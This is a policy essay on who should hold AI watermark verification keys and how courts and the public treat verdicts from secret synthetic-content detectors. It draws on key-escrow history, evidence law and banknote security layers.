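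A leak can also undermine past verdicts. Suppose a newspaper checks a video in March and the key leaks in June. The March verdict is still sound, because nobody else could have made the mark then, and a signed and dated copy of the result would prove when the check took place. The same check in July would prove little. But a careful thief will use the key rarely, so the provider may not discover the leak until December. If the provider cannot work out when the leak happened, every verdict since it started using the key becomes doubtful.

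Police who find a suspicious video only need to know whether it carries a watermark, and the provider can tell them without handing over the key. This differs from intercepting an encrypted message, which police need to read. Anyone can check a digital signature with a public key, but no practical watermark yet allows this safely, so someone, not necessarily the state, has to keep the key secret and run the check.

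The objection about scale is much weaker for watermarks. The cryptographers of 1997 imagined thousands of escrow agents looking after tens of millions of keys, whereas only 103 organisations had signed the providers' part of the EU's Code by mid-November. But each watermark key is more useful to a thief, because it may cover everything a provider generates for months, whereas a Clipper key decrypted the calls of one device.

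Coercion is more worrying for watermarks than for encryption. Apple could respond to the British order by withdrawing a feature, and it held no keys for users who still had the feature. An AI provider always holds its watermark key, so it can always hand it over, and in the EU it cannot stop marking its output. Secrecy would also do more damage, because if a government secretly obtained a watermark key, fact-checkers around the world would go on trusting a mark that the government could forge.

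### When a watermark names its user

A watermark can also carry information about the person who generated the content. The AI companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 said their watermarks need not identify users, but Srinivasan points out that they didn't rule out doing so. Identifying users would make it easier to hold them accountable. If someone used a chatbot to write threats or an image generator to make abuse material, investigators could read the account number from the content itself.

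A simple way to do this would be to give each account its own secret set of favoured words. The tester would then compare a text with every account's set, which greatly increases the risk of a false match. With a million accounts and a false positive rate of 0.1% for each, an ordinary text would match about 1,000 accounts by chance. To keep the overall chance of wrongly naming someone at 0.1%, the provider would have to lower the rate for each account to one in a billion.

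Stricter cut-offs need longer texts. If half the words match by chance in unmarked text and 70% match in marked text, a marked passage would typically need about 60 words to pass the 0.1% cut-off, but about 225 to pass the one-in-a-billion cut-off. A short social media post would therefore often be long enough to show that AI wrote it but too short to show whose account produced it.

If watermarks identify individual users, a leaked verification key, like a leaked encryption key, can expose past secrets. Anyone with the keys could find out who generated a marked anonymous post, such as a leaflet criticising a government or a complaint about an employer. People often use AI to translate or polish their own words, so the mark could expose authors who thought they were anonymous. Changing the keys would not protect posts that are already public. A forger could also frame a particular person,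 which is worse than falsely blaming a company's system.

The benefit is doubtful, as Clipper's was, because criminals who knew about the identifiers could reword the text or use a downloaded model without a watermark, while ordinary users would remain traceable.

Providers could reduce the danger by embedding a random reference number and keeping a private list that links numbers to accounts. Someone with the key would then learn only the number, and the police would need a court order to get the name. The provider should use a new number each time. If the number stayed the same for each account, the key holder could still see that two posts came from the same person, and identifying the author of one would identify the author of the rest. China's hidden labels already carry a reference number, but in metadata, which is far easier to remove than a good image watermark.

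### Five possible custodians

Every complete copy of a key gives thieves another place to steal it from. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 2% chance of leaking its copy in any year, and that leaks are independent.

| Who holds the key | Chance of a leak within ten years |
|---|---|
| The provider alone | 18% |
| The provider, with a full copy at one regulator | 33% |
| The provider, with a full copy at a regulator in each of the 27 EU countries | 99.7% |
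| The provider, with one half at each of two other bodies | 21% |

The number of countries that would qualify matters because a provider that gives its key to one government will find it hard to refuse the others (third row). Splitting can make a deposited copy fairly safe, but no arrangement can bring the risk below that of the provider's own copy (last row).

| Custodian | Who could forge the mark? | Risk of a leak | Risk of coercion | If the provider closes | If the state publishes fakes |
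|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Its own staff | No extra copy | Governments can order it to cooperate | The key may be lost or sold | Little conflict, unless the state is a major customer |
| Regulator | Its staff too | One extra copy | Depends on its independence from ministers | The key survives | Some conflict |
| Intelligence or police agency | An agency that may want to | One extra copy, probably well guarded | It belongs to the state already | The key survives | Direct conflict |
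| Independent body | Its staff, for every provider that deposits a key | One theft may expose many keys | The host country can put pressure on it | The key survives | Little conflict, if the state doesn't fund it |
| Several parties jointly | Only holders who collude | One share reveals nothing | Several holders have to give in | The key survives, if they can spare a lost share | Little conflict, if the state doesn't control enough shares |

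The provider is the natural holder of the verification key while it is in business. It has a strong interest in protecting the key, because forged marks would lead people to blame it for content its systems never produced. But it is a poor holder when it is itself accused, because it can deny that a text carries its mark.

A regulator has no product to defend, but holding the key would weaken its cases. If it fined a provider over a harmful text and relied mainly on a watermark as evidence, the provider could reply that the regulator's staff were able to forge it.

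An intelligence agency would probably guard a key better than a small regulator could, although the Shadow Brokers leaks showed that the NSA can lose secrets too. An intelligence agency's main disadvantage is a conflict of interest, because an agency that publishes fakes could also use the key to discredit genuine footage of its own side's crimes. Even if it never did, anyone caught on film could claim that it had. Police forces have less reason to publish fakes, except perhaps false identities for undercover work.

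Srinivasan suggests a non-profit organisation modelled on ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. It could keep a register of watermarks and either run the detectors itself or take them over when a developer closes. Charging for each query would pay for the service and discourage people from testing thousands of altered copies. Charging developers instead would keep checks free for users. He also advises giving each model its own mark, so that one leaked key doesn't compromise the others. This wouldn't help if someone stole all the keys the organisation held. ICANN is based in California, so an American court could give it orders.

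Joint custody does best in most columns, but it is poorly suited to frequent use. A detector needs the complete key, so holders who ran daily checks would have to combine their shares each time, and the machine that combined them would become the new target. The two-key watermark that Milis and colleagues studied would partly avoid this problem, because two custodians could each hold one key, run their own test and share only the totals. But someone who stole one of these keys could forge some texts, whereas one half of a properly split key is useless.

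Joint custody therefore suits keys that people rarely need. The provider can keep the keys for everyday checks, and joint holders can keep a sealed copy in case the provider disappears. The joint holders should not all answer to the same government, as Clipper's escrow agents did. A court, a press association and a university in three different countries would be much harder to coerce together.

### Verdicts instead of keys

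Governments can do most of their verification by querying a detector. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) argues that even auditors testing whether a company's watermark works should submit content and see the results without access to the key. It proposes NIST as the certifier, with a more agile consortium developing the tests. Governments would then learn how reliable a watermark is without being able to forge it.

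Police and intelligence agencies can object that a query reveals to the company which files interest them. An agency investigating a leak may not want to send the leaked document to an AI provider, and an agency investigating the provider won't want to send it files. Giving agencies a sealed detector would be better than handing over the key. This tamper-resistant device holds the key, runs the test and returns only a verdict. Banks protect their keys in similar devices, called hardware security modules. An agency could use the detector on its own premises, without a network connection.

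Sealing a detector is not enough to protect it, because Blaze got around Clipper's safeguards without opening his chip, by querying it thousands of times. A sealed detector should therefore limit and count its queries, much as the later Clipper cards were supposed to count invalid fields. It should also never report scores, which would give a forger most of the benefit of having the key. Well-equipped attackers will eventually break some sealed devices, especially if they own the device and have years to work on it. A provider should therefore give each agency a detector only for the marks it needs to check, and recall it when the need ends.

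### Changing keys

Providers must keep old keys because marked content stays in circulation for years. They can limit the damage from a leak by changing keys regularly and generating each new key independently of the last. If a provider changes its key every month, a thief who steals one key can forge only that month's marks. The thief also couldn't use a March key to pass off a real photograph of a June event as AI-generated, because nobody could have generated the picture before the event.

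Changing keys makes false alarms more likely, because the detector has to test a file against every key that might have marked it. With 24 monthly keys and a false positive rate of 0.1% for each, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 2.4%. The provider can bring the total back to 0.1% by using a cut-off of about one in 24,000 for each key. In the earlier example, a marked passage would then typically need about 97 words instead of 60. That is a modest increase in exchange for limiting the damage from a leaked key to one month, though it would matter for short posts. If users know roughly when content first appeared, the detector can skip the later keys.

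Only the detector needs retired keys, whereas the computers that generate content need the current key or values calculated from it. A provider can therefore remove retired keys from its generating systems and keep them in a few hardware modules.

### Logs and joint authorisation

Clipper's agents logged the creation and storage of keys, each request and each deletion. Denning and Smid acknowledged that logs reveal abuse only after it has happened, but considered them a strong deterrent. The Justice Department sponsored the scheme and was also responsible for auditing it. Someone outside the organisation that holds a watermark key should keep a copy of the key's logs and check them.

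Logs can create a privacy problem. A list of the files a newspaper has checked would show what its reporters are investigating. Srinivasan favours banning detection services from storing or selling submitted content. A log of the account, the time and the number of queries would be enough to reveal a stolen password or an attempt to defeat the detector through repeated queries, without keeping the files.

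Nobody should be able to export a key alone. Clipper required two people to open each safe, and a hardware module can similarly be set to release a key only after staff from separate departments approve. This also protects the staff, because a blackmailer could not get a key by threatening just one employee.

Opening a deposited key should be harder still. The holders would need a public reason, such as a provider's closure, and should announce that they are opening it. Since this would happen rarely, they could take weeks to check each request, which would greatly reduce the risk from forged paperwork. In 2015, cryptographers feared that urgent access would rule out split and offline keys, but nobody needs a closed provider's watermark key within two hours.

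### When a provider closes

Depositing a key only when its provider closes would avoid having an extra copy for most of the key's life. But companies often close in disorder. Staff leave, servers go offline, and whoever sells the remaining assets may not know that the key is needed to check millions of images. The key might also end up with a buyer who wants to use it.

Providers should therefore deposit split shares while they are still healthy, and the holders should open them only if the provider closes or stops running its detector. In the example above, this raises the ten-year risk of a leak from 18% to 21%, which seems acceptable to keep old content checkable. Each provider should also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each key when it starts using the key, so that the holders can later check that the combined shares match. Otherwise they might discover, after the company has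 gone, that it deposited the wrong key.

Under the EU's Code, abandoned detectors already go to market surveillance authorities, and each authority that received a complete copy could leak the means to forge the mark. It would be safer to give the authorities a sealed detector, or access to one that an independent body runs for all of them. That body should also publish a warning when a forged mark appears, because a company that has closed cannot replace its key.

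## Will courts and the public accept a verdict whose method is secret?

A sealed detector or a split key keeps forgers out, but it also prevents everyone else from checking the verdict. American courts have handled enough secret technical evidence that their response is fairly predictable. They often let investigators use a secret tool, but they are reluctant to let a conviction depend on one. The public will sometimes believe an unexplained official verdict, mostly when somebody outside the agency can reach the same conclusion by another method.

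### What a party needs to challenge a technical verdict

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party offering expert testimony to show that it is more likely than not the product of reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether the method has been tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. A secret detector could do well on testing and error rate, since an agency can test it on hidden files and publish the error rate, but it would do badly on outside review.

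The opposing party needs to know which version of the detector was used, which copy of the file it examined, the score, the cut-off, and the detector's record on similar material. An error rate measured on clean studio speech is a poor guide to accuracy on a walkie-talkie recording. The opposing party also needs a witness to cross-examine and usually its own expert. *The End of Reality?* (2025), from NAPCO, an association of American court leaders, puts the cost of a digital forensic expert at a few hundred dollars for hourly advice to several thousand for a project. But even a hired expert cannot rerun the test if only one agency has the detector.

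Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must also give the defence evidence that is favourable to the accused and important to the case. If police run a secret detector on the prosecution's own video and it labels the video synthetic, prosecutors cannot withhold the result just because the tool is secret. The duty covers the prosecutor and everyone working on the case, but it is less clear whether it covers an intelligence agency that tested the same video for its own purposes.

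### When the secret and the prosecution collided

In February 2015 the FBI seized Playpen, a child abuse site on the Tor network, which hides its users' internet addresses. Agents kept the site running for about two weeks and used a flaw in Tor's browser to make visitors' computers report their real addresses. One address led them to Jay Michaud, a school administrator in Washington State. Agents searched his home under a warrant, and prosecutors charged him.

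Michaud's lawyers asked for the complete code of the hacking tool. The FBI gave them the part that collected the address but withheld the exploit that let it into the computer. The defence argued that without the exploit, no one could check whether the tool had done more than the warrant allowed. In May 2016 Judge Robert Bryan found that the defence had a right to see the code and that the government had a right to withhold it. He therefore excluded the evidence obtained with the tool, including what agents had found in Michaud's home. In March 2017 prosecutors asked to dismiss the case rather than disclose the exploit, though they kept the option of charging him again.

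*United States v. Michaud* is the best-known example of the government giving up a prosecution to keep a technical secret, but it is not typical. Most judges in the many other Playpen cases refused similar requests to disclose the exploit. They generally found that the defence had not shown how seeing it would help, since the charges rested on images from the defendants' own computers.

Software that interprets DNA has produced a longer dispute. When a sample contains several people's DNA, programs calculate how much more probable the mixture is if the suspect contributed to it than if a stranger did. The company behind one program, TrueAllele, treats the source code as a trade secret. A California appeal court let it keep the code from the defence in *People v. Chubbs* (2015), but a New Jersey appeal court ordered access in *State v. Pickett* (2021) under a protective order, which limits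 who may see the code and what they may do with it.

New York's case is the most instructive because the defence was able to examine the code. The city medical examiner's office had written its own program, and in 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to disclose the code to a defendant's expert. He found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations in a way its users might not know about. The laboratory defended its results, but the defence had not learned of this from the laboratory's own validation. Caproni is now a member of the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026).

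Britain's Post Office scandal shows what can happen when defendants can't examine a system. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely on figures from an accounting system called Horizon. The system had faults that could make money appear to be missing. English courts presumed that computers worked properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the defendants didn't have the records they needed to show that Horizon was faulty.

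A leak of TrueAllele's code would mainly hurt the company's business, because nobody can change their DNA to fool it. A leak of a synthetic content detector's weights would let people evade the detector almost every time, so a judge could justify stricter conditions than in *Pickett*, such as requiring the defence's expert to examine the detector on a machine that stays in a secure room.

The Classified Information Procedures Act, which governs secrets in American criminal trials, already allows something similar. Prosecutors can offer a summary or an admission in place of a classified document if it gives the defendant substantially the same ability to mount a defence as the document would. If the judge finds the substitute inadequate and the government still refuses to disclose the document, the judge can dismiss the charge.

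For a detector, a blind test might be a better substitute than a summary. The defence would collect 100 files like the disputed one, some genuine and some synthetic, and the agency would classify them without knowing which were which. The agency would reveal only its 100 verdicts, not the detector's weights. If the detector made two mistakes, its true error rate on such material could still plausibly be as high as 7%, so the test wouldn't justify a conviction by itself. But the court would learn more from it than from a general accuracy figure.

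### The American rules on AI evidence

The federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has spent three years on two draft rules, and neither is in force.

Draft Rule 707 concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from an AI system. Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on such a system, but not when a police officer presses a button and reads out the answer. The draft would hold that answer to the same standard of reliability as expert testimony. A detector's verdict offered without an expert is an example of such evidence.

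The committee published the draft in August 2025. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, comments closed on 16 February 2026, and in June the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafters, declined to advance the rule. Critics told the drafters that the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some thought there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that prosecutors were already offering AI output without experts.

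The revised draft that Furman sets out applies to "artificial intelligence" instead and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate.

The explanatory note would cause more trouble for a secret detector than the rule itself would. It tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether independent evaluators and the opponent have access to it, and whether the opponent has learned enough about how and why it works. A secret detector could satisfy the first consideration but would struggle with the other two. None of them is a strict requirement, and the note accepts that good validation can make up for a system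 that nobody can explain. But a judge is likely to have much less patience with a system whose owner refuses to explain it.

Draft Rule 901(c) deals with suspected deepfakes. At present, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that a video is what the party says it is, and testimony from a knowledgeable witness is usually enough. Under the draft, someone who claims that AI fabricated the video would have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it did. The party offering the video would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The draft's note warns that a witness's word will not ordinarily be enough at this stage, since a good fake can fool the witness too.

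Suppose a defendant offers a genuine video that supports an alibi, and the prosecution's secret detector flags it. Under this design, if the judge accepts the flag as sufficient evidence of fabrication, the defendant must prove that the video is authentic, perhaps without learning why the detector flagged it. Judges deciding such preliminary questions are not bound by most rules of evidence, so they could consider a detector result that no jury would hear. The rule should therefore state that a party cannot meet the first requirement with a test it refuses to let the other side examine.

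Most challengers would not need a detector. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), the committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of eight facts that could support a challenge, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it. Brinsa, a consultant, counts at most two of them as things a person could see or hear in the recording.

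The committee has held back because it has found few cases. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges in January 2026, and 15 of the 931 who replied had seen a party challenge an exhibit as a deepfake. Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford-based research centre, notes that only five of those 15 thought rule changes were worth considering. The survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. It also did not cover state courts, and a Virginia judge has called family cases there a hotbed of fabricated images.

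Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee in Boston in October that she didn't believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future, and that company watermarks would improve without becoming completely reliable. The committee had still not approved either draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, Rule 707 may not take effect for more than three years, as Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May.

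Meanwhile, judges are using the old rules. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes an Iowa Supreme Court ruling that merely raising the possibility of a deepfake does not keep a video out of evidence. In that case, *State v. Amyda*, a woman received a video of a man sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never found the device that recorded it, but she recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. His lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had altered this video. The court affirmed the conviction.

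Other judges have been more lenient. The law student Audrey Mitchell describes a case in which a court let the defence question an agent about possible AI manipulation even though the lawyer could offer no support for the theory. Canada's guidance for judges takes a middle position, according to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026). Judges should decide a claim of fakery on the rest of the evidence, without accepting it just because the technology exists or dismissing it without consideration.

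### The liar's dividend

The lawyers Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that public awareness of fakes gives to people caught doing something wrong. As deepfakes become better known, it gets easier to dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested whether this works on voters, using five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each main party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. None of the four was still in office or running for it.

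In the two main experiments, some participants read about the remark and others watched it on video. Some then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake and either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed opponents. Participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

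The table shows how much the false claim increased support compared with silence, in standard deviations. A gain of 0.2 would move an average participant past about 8% of the others.

| How participants saw the scandal | "Nobody can tell what is true" | "My opponents are behind this" |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No significant gain | No significant gain |
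| Video, November 2022 | No significant gain | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim of fakery. The claims reduced opposition even among supporters of the other party. The researchers were less sure why the claims had this effect. Only the last experiment, which asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, found that the claims reduced belief in the scandal, from 44% to about 36%.

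The word "fake" may not account for the whole effect, since politicians were denying things successfully long before deepfakes. In another of the experiments, claiming misinformation worked better than apologising by 0.10 standard deviations, but its lead over a plain denial was small enough to be chance.

The weak results for video are reassuring but old. The last experiment ended in November 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI-generated video. The only gain for video appeared in that round, and Schiff and colleagues suggest that growing awareness of deepfakes or the elections held just before might explain it. A politician caught on video in late 2026 could probably gain more from falsely claiming it was a deepfake than one in 2021.

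The most useful result for a government with a detector came from a side test. When a fact-check rejected the politician's false claim, the gain in support disappeared. That gain was only 0.08 standard deviations, so the result is fragile. The test also did not compare a fact-check that explained its reasoning with one that did not, or an official source with an independent one. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether keeping a method secret makes a verdict less credible.

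Research on labels suggests that people respond to a verdict even when it is wrong. In a 2024 experiment with nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that the label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate even when they were true and written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false". An agency that wrongly labels a genuine video is therefore likely to do some damage.

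But a correct label does not undo all the harm of a fake. In three experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky of the University of Bristol showed people a deepfake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing or a crime. Many still relied on the video when judging the person, even though they believed a warning that it was fake.

Judges can restrain the liar's dividend in court by controlling what lawyers say, but no one has this power over a press conference. The note to draft Rule 901(c) cites a federal appeal court that upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defendant hadn't connected the demonstration to his case. It also cites a suit against the city of Troy, New York, in which the defence lawyer argued without basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, but the court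 then overturned the judgment.

### Why people might believe an unexplained verdict

US agencies' unexplained statements about election videos in 2024 are a reasonable test. The Pennsylvania ballot video appeared on 24 October. Bucks County's election board announced the same day that the envelopes and other materials shown were not authentic. Researchers at Clemson University linked the video to a Russian network they were already following. The federal agencies issued their statement on 25 October.

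Much the same happened with the Georgia video, which the Secretary of State called false on the evening of 31 October, a day before the agencies did. CNN later reported that an American who posted the video said a pro-Kremlin propagandist had paid him $100 to do so. On 4 November the agencies blamed Russia for a third video, a staged interview about election fraud in Arizona, after that state's Secretary of State had rejected its claims.

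In all three cases, the public could learn that the video was false without the agencies, because an election office knows what its envelopes look like and who is on its register. The agencies added the attribution to Russia, which was harder for outsiders to check, though the Clemson researchers and the paid American gave it some independent support. The agencies' reputation probably mattered least to the people most likely to share such videos, many of whom already distrusted the agencies. The quick response helped, but it came mainly from local officials.

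Ukraine has shown that a quick response to a fake can work without a detector. In early March 2022, its government warned that Russia might release a fake video of President Zelensky surrendering. When one appeared two weeks later, Zelensky answered it the same day with a video of his own. That response depended on a living president whom people could see and hear, and the same approach would not help with a supposed recording of a private conversation.

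Once people doubt that an agency is honest, its honesty matters more than its accuracy. The detector in the earlier example, with its 1% false positive rate, was right in about 99% of its flags when half the videos were synthetic. That figure holds only for a reader who trusts the agency to report the result faithfully. For a reader who suspects that the agency would call one in five genuine videos fake, the chance that a flagged video is synthetic is only about 83%. For one who suspects it would do so with one in two, the chance falls to 66%.

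Publishing the 1% error rate won't reassure suspicious readers, because they distrust the agency rather than the detector. They need a check that the agency does not control, such as the original footage, a watermark result from a provider, or a newsroom's own examination. The agency can help by releasing an unedited copy of the suspect file with its verdict, which reveals nothing about the detector.

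### Officials who were wrong, or altered the image themselves

The public has some reason to distrust official verdicts. After police used force against voters in Catalonia's disputed independence referendum in 2017, the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to questions about images of the violence by saying he had seen fake photos from 2012. Some old photographs were circulating under false captions, but much of the footage was genuine. Schiff and colleagues use his remark as an example of sowing doubt without denying any particular picture. A secret detector would make this tactic easier, since a minister could cite a technical finding that no one could inspect.

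Former officials can also damage an agency's standing. In October 2020, 51 former US intelligence officials wrote in a letter that the release of emails said to come from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, whose father was then running for president, had the "earmarks" of a Russian information operation. They acknowledged that they had no evidence of Russian involvement and did not know whether the emails were genuine. In 2024, federal prosecutors presented data from the laptop as genuine at Hunter Biden's trial. Critics still cite the letter as a reason to distrust intelligence agencies when they call something Russian, although it was not a government verdict and did not concern AI.

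Governments sometimes release altered images too. In July 2008, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a photograph of four missiles taking off. Agence France-Presse distributed it, then withdrew it after finding that someone had apparently added one of the missiles by copying parts of the others. In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a Minnesota activist, in which she appeared to be sobbing. Reporters found that it was otherwise the same photograph as one the Secretary of Homeland Security had already posted, in which she looked composed. A White House spokesman responded that "the memes will continue."

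People discovered both alterations by comparing images, without a secret tool. The second is especially awkward for American agencies because CISA belongs to the department whose secretary posted the genuine version, and it would have to answer to the White House if it judged a White House image to be fake. It could not be expected to announce such a finding quickly, and people who know this will give less weight to both its verdicts and its silence.

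A government that has been secretive for long enough can face disbelief even when it publishes only genuine images. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, fell ill in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. When his government released a video of him at New Year, opponents suggested that it was a deepfake. Soldiers attempted a coup a week later, and Schiff and colleagues cite the allegation as one cause. If the same government had announced, without explanation, that a detector had found the video genuine, it would have done little to reassure the doubters.

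### Can a secret detector just provide leads?

The best reply to these objections is that a detector's verdict need not serve as the evidence. Investigators can use a detector to choose which of ten thousand files to examine, and can then find proof that anyone may check: the original footage, the generator's records, the payment to the person who posted the video, or a confession. South Korea's police planned to use their software this way.

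The law already tolerates leads from sources that nobody can explain, such as drug-sniffing dogs. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a dog's alert can justify a search if the dog has performed reliably in controlled tests and the defendant has a chance to challenge that record. A detector could meet the same standard even if its weights stay secret, but the defendant would need to know it had been used in order to challenge its record.

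Britain has gone further and generally bars intercepted phone calls and messages from criminal trials. Police may use them as intelligence but must find other evidence for court. This protects interception methods, and prosecutors have still won serious cases. To keep trials fair, the law lets prosecutors see intercepted material and, in exceptional circumstances, lets a judge see it too.

The approach fails when investigators hide the lead itself. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration passed tips from wiretaps, informants and intelligence intercepts to local police, and that agents learned to "recreate" the investigation so that the tip never appeared in court, a practice known as parallel construction. Police were typically told to look for a particular vehicle and find a reason to stop it. A defendant who never hears of the tip cannot question whether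 the surveillance behind it was legal. Supporters of the practice argued that it protected sources and had long been used.

Police have treated technology the same way. Several American forces signed agreements with the FBI not to discuss devices that locate a suspect's phone by imitating a mobile phone mast. When a Baltimore judge threatened in 2014 to hold a detective in contempt for refusing to explain how officers had found a phone, prosecutors withdrew the evidence.

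Even if investigators obtain a lead lawfully, keeping it secret can mislead a jury. Suppose a detector screens uploads from 100,000 innocent people and wrongly flags 1% of them. Investigators look into all 1,000 and find something suspicious about one in 50, perhaps a subscription to an image generator that could have made the content and a grudge against the person depicted. Twenty innocent people now face evidence that looks persuasive on its own. If jurors believe the police began with the grudge, they will find the subscription hard to dismiss as a coincidence, but they would find it much less convincing if they knew the police began with 1,000 names.

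How much a detector's secrecy matters depends on the strength of the open evidence. If investigators find the project file for the fake on a suspect's computer, along with drafts and messages planning its release, the detector that led them there has little bearing on guilt. The Playpen cases were mostly of this kind, which is why so many judges let them proceed. But the search of the computer still has to be lawful. If an officer cited the detector to obtain the warrant, the detector's reliability decides whether the search was justified, and the defence must be able to question it. Judge Bryan disagreed with most of his colleagues on this point.

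A workable rule would let the agency keep the detector's weights and the traces it relies on secret, but require prosecutors to disclose that a detector was used, how many people or files it flagged, and its error rate on similar material. These disclosures would do little to help anyone evade the detector. Where even the detector's existence is secret, prosecutors should at least have to tell the judge about it, and the judge could order disclosure or exclude the evidence that the detector led to.

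A recent Texas case suggests why defendants need to know where evidence came from. Federal prosecutors charged someone based on recordings from a confidential informant, according to Brinsa. The recordings were fabricated, though nobody has established that AI was involved. Prosecutors later dropped the case without giving a reason on the public docket, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught it.

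## Can some layers be public while others stay secret?

Courts and voters accept a secret test more readily when they can also run a test of their own. For decades, central banks have taught the public to check some features of a banknote, designed others for machines in shops and commercial banks, and kept a few secret. Governments could copy much of this approach for synthetic content, as long as the detector they share differs substantially from the one they keep secret.

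### Who can check what on a banknote

The European Central Bank grades banknote security features by who can check them, and the whole industry uses its scale, according to Reconnaissance's *Level 1, 2, 3 and 4 security features*. Anyone can check level 1 features with the naked eye. Level 2 features need a tool or a machine. Level 3 features are usually rare chemicals that only the sensors in high-speed sorting machines can identify. Beyond these, central banks and police can examine a note in a forensic laboratory.

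The level 1 security features on a euro note include a hologram and a number printed in special ink. The Bank of Finland's *Recognition of banknotes* advises people to always check several features, and adds that cashiers can use ultraviolet lamps, infrared devices and magnifying glasses. According to de Heij's *Banknote design for retailers and public* (2010), the ECB wanted its second series of notes to have six features for the public, at least six for retailers and commercial sorting machines, and four to six for central banks.

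The dollar has similar layers. The simplest machines that accept dollars may sense a single property, such as a magnetic pattern, while the best take ten or more measurements, according to the US National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006). The Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints the notes, has also asked industry for features that even experts would find hard to identify, according to Route Fifty's *BEP seeks machine-readable counterfeit detection* (2021).

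The middle layer catches most forgeries. Timmermans, an official at the National Bank of Belgium, told a conference in 2013 that private cash handlers were catching more than 95% of forged euro notes. Central banks have to tell the makers of those handlers' machines a good deal about the notes. They let machine makers test the new euro notes more than 20 months before the launch, as Heinonen, a former ECB director of banknotes, recalls in a history from the Bank of Finland. He says central bank sorting catches fakes that have passed every other test.

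### When forgers copy a feature

Central banks expect forgers to copy features eventually. The National Research Council concluded that a dedicated counterfeiter could simulate any feature of any country's currency. In 1989 a bank teller in Manila noticed a suspicious dollar note that turned out to be the first of the highly deceptive "Supernotes". The Richmond Fed lists a redesign of the dollar in 1990.

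Timmermans pointed out that a forger could test fake banknotes by opening a bank account under a false name and feeding them into a deposit machine until it accepted one. Someone who can query a synthetic content detector could test fakes in the same way. If a forger succeeded, central banks would have to suspend the affected machines and take over much of the sorting those machines do, perhaps for months.

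Central banks would still recognise the fakes, because the forger would not have copied the level 3 features. Timmermans suggested watching for a rise in the share of counterfeits that only central banks catch, since that would show that a forger had beaten the shared machines. The secret layer can therefore reveal when the other layers have failed, which may be more useful than the extra fakes it catches.

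If forgers copy one level 3 feature, a central bank can rely on the others while it designs a replacement. De Heij also describes dormant features, which a central bank prints on its notes but doesn't advertise until forgers have copied the well-known ones. He reports that many central banks accept up to about 50 counterfeits per million genuine notes and treat 100 as an alarm. The euro had 14 per million in 2025, according to Disruption Banking (2026).

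A secret feature can also be discovered without a leak. In 2002 the computer scientist Markus Kuhn experimented with a colour copier that would not copy banknotes, and worked out that it recognised a pattern of small circles on the 10-euro note. Issuers had never announced the pattern, but anyone who owned such a copier had a working detector to experiment on.

### Where the comparison breaks

A central bank designs every genuine note it issues, so it can add a feature to new notes and withdraw the old ones. Nobody has that control over synthetic content. It comes from many providers, and some people make it with downloaded models because those models add no watermark.

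Banknote features also mark genuine notes. A forger has to add a chemical they may not know about, and a note without it fails the test. Forensic detectors and watermarks instead recognise or mark fakes. Someone can evade them just by disturbing a trace, so passing the test doesn't prove that a file is genuine. Signed metadata from a camera is the closest equivalent to a banknote feature.

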